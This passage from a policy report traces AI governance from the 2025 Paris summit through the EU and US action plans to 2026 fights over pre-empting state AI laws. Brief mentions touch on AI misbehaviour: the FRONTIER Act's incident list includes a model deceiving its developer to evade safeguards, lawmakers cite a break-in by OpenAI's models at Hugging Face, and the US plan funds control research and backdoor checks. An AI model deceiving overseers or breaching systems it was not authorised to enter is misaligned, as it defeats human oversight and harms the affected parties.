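| 6 February | All member states approve it |
| 10 February | Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, says Britain is still negotiating |
| 11 February | The UK and the United States do not sign |

Kyle's remarks on 10 February come closest to being evidence of contact. He told *Politico* that Britain was "engaging fully with the French" and called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely". He may have meant talks about the declaration or only the relationship in general.

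The next day, the prime minister's spokesperson said officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to take literally, since the American objections were in the press before Kyle spoke, but it could be true if Washington had not formally told London what it would do or why. Another spokesman said "This isn't about the US." On 12 February, the minister Alex Norris also denied that Britain was just following the Americans (LBC, *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, 2025).

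Some observers were not persuaded by Britain's explanation. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Paris AI Summit* attributes the refusal partly to "strategic alignment with the US", though this is an inference from the two governments' behaviour. The dates suggest that Britain could also have refused for its own reasons. EU governments had approved a final text four days before Kyle said that Britain was negotiating, so he may have been asking for changes that the French could no longer easily make.

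Ministers did not say in any of these statements whether British and American officials had discussed the declaration, whether the United States had asked Britain not to sign, or which British changes the French had rejected. The public statements also do not establish whether Britain would have signed if the United States had, which would be the most useful fact to know.

### How others judged the summit

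Many people who worry about frontier models were disappointed. Experts who spoke to Transformer had called the draft a "wasted opportunity" before the summit began. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The British defence think tank RUSI wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the summit had "pivoted to boosterism".

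A government could have refused to sign the summit statement because it wanted stronger rules, as the Future of Life Institute recommended. Other critics thought Britain should have signed anyway. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that staying out damaged the country's credibility.

The Oxford ethicists thought the earlier summits had dwelt too much on threats to human existence, and they welcomed the declaration's inclusion of sustainability, human rights and the future of work. Harm to workers or the environment is also a risk that governments can regulate. On this view, the organisers had turned to different risks, and saying less about frontier safety was not necessarily a retreat from risk-focused governance.

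Business groups and advocates of light regulation supported the US and UK governments, which had refused to sign the summit declaration. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. Tech Monitor reported that the British trade body UKAI backed the UK's decision not to sign.

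Macron's closing speech, given after Vance had left, was the closest the organisers came to a reply. He also wanted to cut red tape, according to the German broadcaster DW, but insisted that people would not trust AI without regulation. "If we break the trust, AI will divide the world," he said, and he asked governments to stop treating risk and opportunity as a choice between two sides. He answered the American case against regulation better than he answered the safety researchers, who wanted governments to deal with particular dangers from frontier models.

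## The EU AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025

In Paris, Ursula von der Leyen had promised both to keep the AI Act and to cut red tape. Two months later, the Commission had to fit both promises into one plan. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, presented the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) on 9 April. The stated goal was to make the EU "a leading AI continent" through work in five areas:

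- Computing power: public supercomputing centres called AI factories, much larger "gigafactories", and more private data centres.
- Data: a strategy for making more data available, and "Data Labs" at the AI factories to pool and clean data from fields such as health and energy.
- Adoption: an Apply AI Strategy for industry and public services. Only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI by 2024.
- Skills: an AI Skills Academy, apprenticeships, and fellowships for researchers from abroad.
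- Regulation: help with complying with the AI Act, and a consultation on whether to simplify it.

Many of the plan's ideas predate Donald Trump's election. Laura Caroli points out in CSIS's *The EU AI Continent Action Plan* that the Commission launched the AI factories in January 2024, and that von der Leyen included several other measures in her programme for a second term that July. Caroli thought the effort to attract foreign researchers looked like an invitation to scientists thinking of leaving the United States.

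### Safety rules as an economic asset

The Commission listed "one single set of safety rules" among the EU's economic strengths, along with its researchers, start-ups and supercomputers. Three months earlier, Matt Clifford had listed lighter regulation among Britain's strengths. The Commission gave two reasons for considering the single set of rules a strength, one about companies that sell AI and one about customers who buy it.

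A common law prevents a fragmented market for sellers, as von der Leyen had argued in Paris. This is a reason to have common rules, whether strict or lenient, because a much weaker law would prevent fragmentation equally well if it applied everywhere.

National authorities enforce much of the Act, so the same text may also be applied differently across the EU. In *Europe can be the AI Continent if we act now* (2025), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE called for a "leaner AI Act" that would avoid a "GDPR-style patchwork", a reference to the uneven application it saw in the EU's privacy law. According to the academic analysis *EU AI Continent Plan*, complex wording adds to this danger because authorities in different countries may interpret it differently.

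The Commission argued that the Act creates trust among buyers. A hospital, for example, cannot easily check whether a diagnostic tool is safe, so it has more reason to buy one if the law makes every supplier test and document its product. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Commission's AI Office, said, "You need the regulation to create trust, and that trust will stimulate innovation" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025)). Unlike the point about fragmentation, this argument supports substantive rules, because a law that demands nothing of suppliers gives buyers little assurance.

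The Commission also called the safety and quality that the Act requires "a selling point for European providers". This argument is less convincing within Europe, because American and Chinese companies must meet the same requirements there. European firms would gain an advantage mainly in other markets, and only if customers there valued compliance with EU law.

Critics thought the Act had the opposite effect on buyers. Castro (2025), in *Brussels Can't Fix AI Adoption Without Fixing Its Regulations*, argued that many businesses avoided AI because they feared trouble with regulators. He directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants lighter EU technology rules. The low adoption figure doesn't settle the dispute because it dates from 2024, before any of the Act's requirements applied. Companies did not yet face compliance costs, though some may have held back in anticipation,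 and the Act had little chance yet to create trust. It could also have both effects, reassuring hospitals while deterring small firms that cannot tell which rules apply to them.

### Help with complying

Section 5 of the plan is titled "Fostering regulatory compliance and simplification". Simplification can mean changing firms' duties, not just helping firms meet their existing ones.

The Commission began by playing down the Act's reach, writing that it imposed requirements "only on high-risk AI applications", which leaves out the bans, the transparency rules for chatbots and the duties for general-purpose models. At the launch, Virkkunen said that around 85% of AI systems remained unregulated, according to Biometric Update's *EU unveils biggest AI strategy yet, including simplifying the AI Act*. Even if she was right, the appliedAI Institute's trouble in classifying systems suggests that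 many firms could not tell whether their systems were among the 85%.

The AI Act Service Desk was the most direct answer to this problem. From July 2025, a team in the AI Office would answer questions free of charge and offer tools such as decision trees. A maker of recruitment software, for example, could use a decision tree to check whether its product counted as high-risk.

The Commission also promised guidelines on how the Act fits with other laws, such as those on medical devices and data protection, and said it would speed up work on technical standards. The Act's requirements are general, and standards can specify how to meet them. For an engineer who must use "good-quality data", a standard can set out which checks to run and which records to keep. The plan set no date for finishing the standards. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* estimated that the Act could still generate up to 60 pieces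 of secondary legislation.

The Commission promised to have its implementing measures ready before the rules they explain took effect. In June 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA Europe (2025) used this promise to argue that the Commission should postpone the Act's timetable. It complained that the guidelines and code of practice for general-purpose models were still missing less than two months before the rules for those models were due to apply. Late guidance can therefore become a reason to change the law, even though guidance does not itself change it.

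The regulatory sandboxes also leave the Act unchanged. The Act already required member states to open them by August 2026, so the plan added no new commitment. It was uncertain whether the sandboxes would help many firms. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) names three challenges in its full title: the authorities' capacity, coordination, and attracting providers.

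### The consultation on "possible simplification"

The consultation was the part of section 5 that could lead to a change in the law. The Commission opened it on the day it launched the plan and intended to close it on 4 June. It wanted to know where "regulatory uncertainty" was holding back AI and how authorities could support companies better. The plan does not mention asking where the Act protects people too little.

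The Commission planned to use the answers to produce more templates, guidance, webinars and training to help firms comply. It would also feed them into a wider review of whether EU digital law, including the AI Act, suited smaller businesses. This review would go "beyond necessary guidance and standards", which leaves few options other than amending the law. Accordingly, "possible simplification of the AI Act" appears in the list of actions at the end of the section.

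Virkkunen was less tentative, telling a European Parliament committee that the consultation was "feeding now our simplification proposal", according to CADE's *Virkkunen's AI Act simplification initiative*. She said she remained committed to the Act's principles but wanted to cut reporting requirements that burdened businesses.

Officials softened the plan's wording on compliance before publishing it. *Europe wants to lighten AI compliance burden for startups*, a Reuters story in BusinessWorld, quotes a draft that referred to an "opportunity to minimize the potential compliance burden". In the final text this became a "need to facilitate compliance", which suggests help with compliance rather than a smaller burden. Yet at the launch Virkkunen spoke of "minimizing regulatory burden", so the Commission's aim had probably not changed.

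Caroli raises the possibility that the Commission held back specific proposals so that it could offer simplification later. The Trump administration was calling foreign digital rules a form of "extortion" against American companies and bringing them into tariff talks. If she is right, American pressure affected the timing of the proposals, but the Commission was bargaining with Washington and had not agreed a common policy with it.

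Section 5 also says that, "in principle", the EU should gain experience with the Act and evaluate its effects before considering any new AI legislation. This most obviously rules out additional duties for companies. The Commission had already dropped one such proposal in February, a directive on who should pay for damage caused by AI. But the same reasoning applies to amendments that loosen the Act, since they are also new legislation and nobody can know which high-risk rules are needlessly burdensome before companies have tried to follow them. The EU did not apply the principle this way in 2026, when it postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI before they had taken effect.

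Footnote 54 to this passage wrongly gives February 2026 as the date when the Act's first bans began to apply. They began to apply on 2 February 2025, two months before the plan came out.

### Technological sovereignty

Technological sovereignty means being able to run and control important technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. The Commission acknowledged that the EU had less data-centre capacity than the United States and China and relied heavily on facilities that others controlled. It said "excessive dependence" on these facilities could put economic security at risk.

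One proposed remedy was public purchasing, which accounts for over 15% of the EU's economic output. The Commission wanted authorities to favour European suppliers in critical sectors and technologies, but left any change to purchasing rules to a later review of EU procurement law. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted public bodies across the EU to buy more AI, because it thought a lack of customers was a bigger problem for European companies than a lack of talent.

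The other remedy was a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant among other things to provide "highly secure EU-based cloud capacity" for the most critical uses. The phrase "EU-based" does not specify ownership, so it could cover a data centre in Frankfurt run by an American company, which must obey American law. In Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP*, Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected that the Commission had not clearly reserved the building of data centres for European companies. She wanted the new act to prefer European cloud providers, which she said could guarantee that foreign governments would not obtain the data.

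Software companies had the opposite worry. BSA, a global trade association for the industry, warned against "cutting off trusted non-European providers" in *'AI Continent' Plan Is a Chance to Promote AI Adoption in Europe* (2025). A hospital that must buy from a European supplier may pay more or get a worse service. The case for accepting these drawbacks is strongest where a foreign government could do serious harm by cutting off the service or reading the data.

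A European-owned data centre would still depend on other countries if its chips came from abroad. The Commission wanted each gigafactory to have more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. According to Shrishak's *The EU AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), these would most likely come from the American company Nvidia. ECFR's *Back to the future* noted that most member states already faced American limits on how many AI chips they could import, and that Trump could tighten the limits to put pressure on Europe. The Commission planned to support European chip design and later manufacturing, but Caroli expected independence to take years. Until then, building sovereign data centres quickly would mean buying more American hardware.

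Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, thought the Commission was copying the large American companies it wanted to depend on less. He argued that it had accepted their belief in ever larger models and data centres while ignoring methods that need less data and computing power.

### Early reactions

The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, published *A first look at the EU's AI Continent Action Plan* the day after the launch. In it, Torchio (2025) called the plan a step in the right direction but doubted that the Commission had the resources for it. By her count, only 10% of the €200 billion that von der Leyen had announced in Paris was new money for gigafactories. She also warned that simplification might turn into deregulation and create uncertainty of its own. She was unsure of the Commission's commitment to enforcing the Act, which was not due to apply fully for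 another two years.

Advocates of lighter rules welcomed the change of direction but noted that companies' duties remained the same. Bhatti (2025), in *EU's AI Ambitions Take a Step Forward, but Regulatory Reform Must Follow*, wrote that the plan would be "window dressing" unless the EU streamlined both the AI Act and the GDPR. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 companies that had pledged €150 billion of the €200 billion, similarly argued that the Act's unclear risk categories made businesses hesitate to adopt AI.

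Digital rights groups feared that the Commission had begun to dismantle the Act. Lazaro Cabrera (2025), in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, conceded that the plan had eased this fear somewhat, because it did not mention reopening the Act's text. But she thought the consultation was a step towards deregulation. She pointed to the Commission's first simplification package, on companies' environmental and social responsibilities, which in her view began as an effort to remove overlapping duties and ended up gutting the laws.

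Virkkunen replied to critics that cutting some reporting requirements would not harm anyone. That depends on which reports she meant. If a firm has to send the same information to two authorities, dropping one copy does no harm. But the Act also makes companies report serious incidents, such as a malfunction that injures someone. As Lazaro Cabrera observes, those reports can reveal dangers that a company missed when it assessed its product. The plan did not specify which requirements might be cut, so in April 2025 no one could check Virkkunen's assurance or her critics' alarm against a proposal.

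By 26 May, less than seven weeks after the launch, the critics had more evidence in press reports that the Commission was considering delaying the Act. In July, 52 organisations, academics and other experts opposed any delay or reopening in 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), complaining of an "absence of credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work.

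## America's AI Action Plan, July 2025

In the spring of 2025, the European Commission asked companies where EU law was holding back AI. The White House planned to ask American businesses much the same question, but it had already concluded in its action plan that the private sector must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces nearly all of the US plan's text.

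Three of Donald Trump's advisers wrote the plan: Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also acting national security adviser. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, they adopted many ideas from more than 10,000 responses to an earlier request for comments, some of them from large AI companies. The plan is 23 pages long. Hujber, writing for the innovation policy organisation SSTI, notes that it identifies more than 90 federal policy actions.

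### Dominance as a matter of national security

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump, who called it a "national security imperative" to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the policy as focused on supremacy in a race with China.

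This is a different reason for haste from the British one. Clifford argued that Britain would lose prosperity and influence if it invested too little. If AI is a race for military and economic power, every American delay also helps a rival. The same reasoning can support some safety measures, because a rival can steal a badly protected model and an army cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably. The White House used the race to argue both for fewer rules and for more work on security.

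The plan has three parts, which the White House called pillars:

- **Accelerate AI Innovation** is the longest. It covers deregulation, free speech, openly available models, the use of AI by business and government, and research.
- **Build American AI Infrastructure** covers permits, electricity, chip factories and skilled workers, along with cybersecurity and the response to AI failures.
- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security** covers exports of American AI, limits on selling chips to rivals, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and protection against engineered diseases.

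Safety has no pillar of its own, and the measures that deal with it are spread over all three.

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three executive orders to carry out some of its recommendations. One speeds up federal permits for data centres. Another gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting packages of American hardware, models and software. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only large language models (the kind used in chatbots) that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. None of the orders carried out the plan's testing, incident response or biosecurity measures.

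### Loosening federal rules

The White House proposed that Kratsios's office ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI. The Office of Management and Budget would work with every agency to revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hindered AI's development or use, including regulations, guidance and policy statements.

The word "unnecessarily" allows rules whose benefits justify their costs. But the White House did not also ask any agency to find places where people have too little protection. The Commission's consultation left this out too.

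How much such a review can achieve depends on the type of rule. An agency can withdraw guidance quickly, but it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will satisfy a court before repealing a regulation. Few federal regulations dealt specifically with AI in 2025, so the review would mostly affect general ones that also apply to it, such as those on medical devices or lending.

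The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. The White House wanted a review of every investigation the FTC had opened under Joe Biden, to make sure that none advanced "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". A theory of liability is an argument about who is responsible for a harm, such as the argument that a toolmaker is responsible for what its customers do with the tool. The review would also cover finished cases, and the government would seek to change or cancel any order or settlement that burdened AI too heavily.

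This measure could free a particular company from an existing duty. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, and cited the plan as a reason. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to produce fake reviews.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms an AI system may cause. The White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", the American term for programmes meant to help under-represented groups.

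CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so NIST had no references to them to delete. The White House may have meant a 2024 companion guide on generative AI, which does discuss them. The framework is voluntary, so the deletions would not release anyone from a duty. They could still matter, because a company that uses the framework as a checklist is less likely to look for a harm that NIST has removed from it.

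**Ideological bias.** The plan also recommends that agencies contract only with developers who keep their frontier language models "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", which is the recommendation behind the "woke AI" order. A developer can avoid this condition by giving up government sales, but the federal government is a large customer, and a company may prefer to train one model for all its buyers. What counts as bias is also unclear. If a developer corrects a model that assumes every engineer is a man, one official may think the developer has removed a bias and another may think it has added one.

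The White House blamed the slow uptake of AI in sectors such as healthcare partly on distrust and on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", so it did not regard all rules as obstacles. The Commission had defended the AI Act with a similar argument about trust. The White House proposed regulatory sandboxes and national standards for particular sectors. NIST would develop the standards with industry but has no power to enforce them.

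### Safety measures and whom they bind

America's AI Action Plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". According to the plan, developers know in general how a language model works but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict.

America's AI Action Plan proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military agency that funds high-risk technology. The programme would cover interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; control, which means keeping a system within limits even when it does not behave as intended; and adversarial robustness, which means resisting inputs designed to make a system fail. Government and university researchers would also organise a hackathon in which outsiders look for weaknesses in AI systems.

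America's AI Action Plan justifies this research on the grounds that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defence and other work "where lives are at stake". Order 14179 had encouraged this kind of argument. The research may also benefit civilians, since a method that shows why a model selected a target could also show why it refused someone a loan. But the plan's argument gives no reason to hold back an already useful model that nobody fully understands.

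The plan assigns the testing of frontier models mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST. CAISI would work with developers to find out whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that because America leads in AI, the dangers of its best models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI would also examine adversaries' models for backdoors, hidden ways of making a system misbehave. The plan does not specify what should happen if an American model fails a test.

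The plan's incident-response measures are meant to limit the damage to essential services when an AI system fails. If an attacker took over an AI agent that helps to run a water company, for example, responders would need to know how to isolate the agent, what it had changed and whether other companies used the same model. The White House wanted NIST to work with industry on standards for such cases. Federal playbooks for cyber incidents would cover AI, and agencies' security chiefs would have to consult their chief AI officers. A new centre led by the Department of Homeland Security would share warnings about AI threats with companies that run critical infrastructure.

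The plan would not require companies to report their own incidents. Agencies would share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate". Biden's order, by contrast, had required developers to give information to the government.

The strictest safety measure concerns synthetic DNA. Researchers can order custom DNA from specialised companies, and someone could use them to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. A careful supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. These checks matter more if AI can guide people through work that once required an expert. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and it wanted "enforcement mechanisms" rather than voluntary assurances. Kratsios's office would also help suppliers share data, so that a customer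 refused by one could not simply go to another.

A private laboratory or an individual without federal funding could still buy from a supplier that does not screen. But the measure may also affect buyers it does not bind, because suppliers that want to sell to American universities would have a commercial reason to start screening.

| Measure | Who must act | What it requires of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
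| Interpretability, control and robustness research | Research agencies | Nothing |
| Tests for cyber and weapons risks | CAISI and security agencies | Nothing; developers take part by agreement |
| Incident response | NIST, Homeland Security, agencies' security chiefs | Nothing; industry helps to write standards |
| Screening of DNA orders | Institutions with federal research funding | Nothing |
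| Ideological neutrality | Agencies that buy language models | Compliance, if they want to sell to those agencies |

The only condition in the table that applies to a developer's models is about ideology. The plan could not create binding duties itself, but it could have recommended that Congress create them, or that the government revive Biden's reporting duty under the Defense Production Act. The plan cites that act as a source of money for manufacturing.

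### From a moratorium to lawsuits

With Biden's order revoked and no general AI statute from Congress, states wrote most of the binding rules for American AI companies. Congress can override state laws with federal law, a power called pre-emption. In the spring of 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The Trump administration supported the moratorium, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

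Three weeks later, the US plan proposed using federal funding instead. Agencies that give out AI-related funds would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI rules interfered with its own work. CSET thought the funding proposal closely mirrored the failed moratorium. It was milder, though, because a state could keep its law and lose some funding. The White House also wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation, but it left federal officials to judge which laws those were.

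Republicans tried again later that year to block state AI laws through a clause in the annual defence bill, but dropped it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the clause "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in".

Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made three complaints about state laws. Fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. Some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models. And some states regulate what happens beyond their borders. He gave agencies several tasks:

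- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to part of the money left over from a federal broadband programme.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state having no such law, or promising not to enforce it while it received the money.
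- The FCC had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

Trump's executive order did not immediately block any state AI laws, although some headlines reported that it had. A president can instruct officials to sue, but a state law stays in force until a judge suspends it, Congress overrides it or the state repeals it. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) argued that an executive order cannot block state laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, also wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" them.

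The government's constitutional argument rests on Congress's power over trade between states, which courts have read as a limit on state laws that burden such trade. Nearly every AI model crosses state lines, so the argument could apply to most state AI laws. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules for pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere produced most of it. A state that sets conditions for AI products sold to its residents can make the same defence.

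### What the December order achieved

The Justice Department announced its task force on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department had not published its list by 27 March, more than two weeks after the deadline, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order's broadband penalty applies to states named in the list, and the FCC's deadline runs from the list's publication.

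Colorado was the main target. Its AI Act of 2024 required precautions against "algorithmic discrimination", such as software unfairly rejecting job applicants from a particular group. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) cites EPIC's view that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had already amended the law before the lawsuits, which therefore cannot explain all of their doubts.

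The FTC (2026) proposed its statement only on 1 July, by a vote of 2 to 0. It argues that a company deceives consumers if it distorts a model's answers for ideological ends without telling them. It also argues that federal law overrides any state law that forces a company to do this, because such a law conflicts with the federal ban on deception. The FTC gave Colorado's act as an example, although Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the rules in question.

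The first step of the argument concerns *undisclosed* aims. A company that tells its customers it has adjusted a model to avoid discrimination does not seem to be deceiving anyone, and it can then obey both laws. EPIC made the more basic objection that the FTC has no authority to override state law. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal and listed a court ruling on the FTC's theory as something to watch for.

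The Justice Department has also intervened in Minnesota, where it filed a statement in August 2026 supporting xAI's lawsuit against the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Order 14365 exempts state child safety laws from the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, but not from lawsuits.

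Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning.

### The California and New York frontier laws

California had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, and so had the most to lose from pre-emption, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). One of them, SB 53, covers frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, two months after the US plan came out, and it took effect in January 2026.

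SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained* sets out the duties of developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and report on those risks to the state every quarter. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

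New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted that the Illinois legislature also passed a frontier AI bill in spring 2026.

SB 53 does not let California officials block the release of a model that looks dangerous. The law mostly requires developers to disclose information, as Biden's order did, but it also requires public frameworks and allows fines. A year after Trump revoked the federal reporting requirement, the largest American developers therefore faced a stricter one from a single state. The White House was trying to remove this binding, risk-focused regulation.

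### Pre-emption in Congress in 2026

Trump's advisers sent Congress their recommendations on 20 March 2026. Under the four-page text, in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. But states could not regulate AI *development* or punish a developer for what someone else did with its model. The second limit would settle the issue behind the Rytr case in the developers' favour.

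SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate AI development, so a bill along these lines would probably override them. The White House proposed no similar duties in their place. It wanted national security agencies to understand frontier models and consult developers about the risks, and it opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

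Members of Congress produced several alternatives:

| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on state AI laws | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Senator Marsha Blackburn, March) | Limits states' power to regulate AI, but also puts new duties on developers | Discussion draft |
| GUARDRAILS Act (Representative Don Beyer and four other Democrats, March) | Repeals Order 14365 and blocks a moratorium | Introduced in the House |
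| Great American AI Act (Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June) | Overrides laws on developing AI, though not on using it, for three years | Discussion draft, partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (the same two, July) | Overrides new state duties for developers in three areas | In committee; under revision in November |
| Senate talks (Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, September) | Overrides state AI laws | No text published by mid-September |

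Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. States would lose power over AI development, and in exchange Congress would replace state duties with federal ones. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) says the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, companies would have to publish safety frameworks and descriptions of each new model. Independent auditors would regularly check whether the companies' precautions were adequate. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

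The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, exactly a year after the US plan. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that increases catastrophic risk. States could not impose new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate those who use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

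These changes won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had rejected the June draft, endorsed the revised version, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports state AI laws, still objected to the pre-emption clause. It also complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

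In November, Trahan moved further towards the states by calling for "floor preemption". Suppose federal law gives companies three days to report an incident and California requires a report within one. A federal ceiling would override California's deadline, while a federal floor would let it stand because it protects people more. A floor would preserve the strictest state laws, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which was Trump's first complaint. Someone would also have to decide which of two quite different laws protects people more.

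Republican senators had meanwhile begun to discuss powers that the US plan did not mention. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to require developers to design their most advanced products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. In July, members of both parties had introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* notes that its sponsors cited the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

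Congress had not passed any pre-emption statute by the end of November 2026. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so a bill that only removes state laws is unlikely to pass there.

### The case for the plan and the case against it

When the plan came out, Rubio explained the administration's reasons, calling victory in the AI race "non-negotiable" because American dominance would bring prosperity, protect national security and keep the world running on American technology (White House, 2025). Business leaders liked the practical measures. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, praised the plan for "removing roadblocks", and the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, supported its work on infrastructure and permits (The American Presidency Project). CSET found the early reaction largely positive, perhaps because many respondents saw their own suggestions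 in the text.

CSET also pointed out that the plan does not mention immigration, a subject that divides Trump's supporters. This omission matters even to people who share the aim of dominance. Many respondents, including Google, had stressed that America needs skilled immigrants to keep its lead in AI talent.

The case for deregulation depends on how much the rules slow American companies down. There is little evidence for it in the case of frontier models. Several large developers had promised at Seoul in 2024 to adopt safety frameworks, so a law requiring them to publish one adds little. SB 53 also doesn't support Trump's worry about start-ups, since its heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The worry is more applicable to Colorado's original law, which also covered ordinary businesses that used AI to make decisions about people.

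Butler called Order 14365 "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now", and EPIC has opposed each later attempt to remove state protections by executive action. He objects to Washington overriding state laws before it has passed its own. In the meantime, nobody would have to tell the public or the government about a dangerous model. Supporters of pre-emption can answer that general laws on fraud and consumer protection would still apply. Those laws work tolerably well for common, limited harms, where a lawsuit can compensate the victim and warn other companies. They offer much less protection against the risks that the White House itself wanted CAISI to test for, such as help with biological weapons, because a court can act only after an attack.

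## The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act

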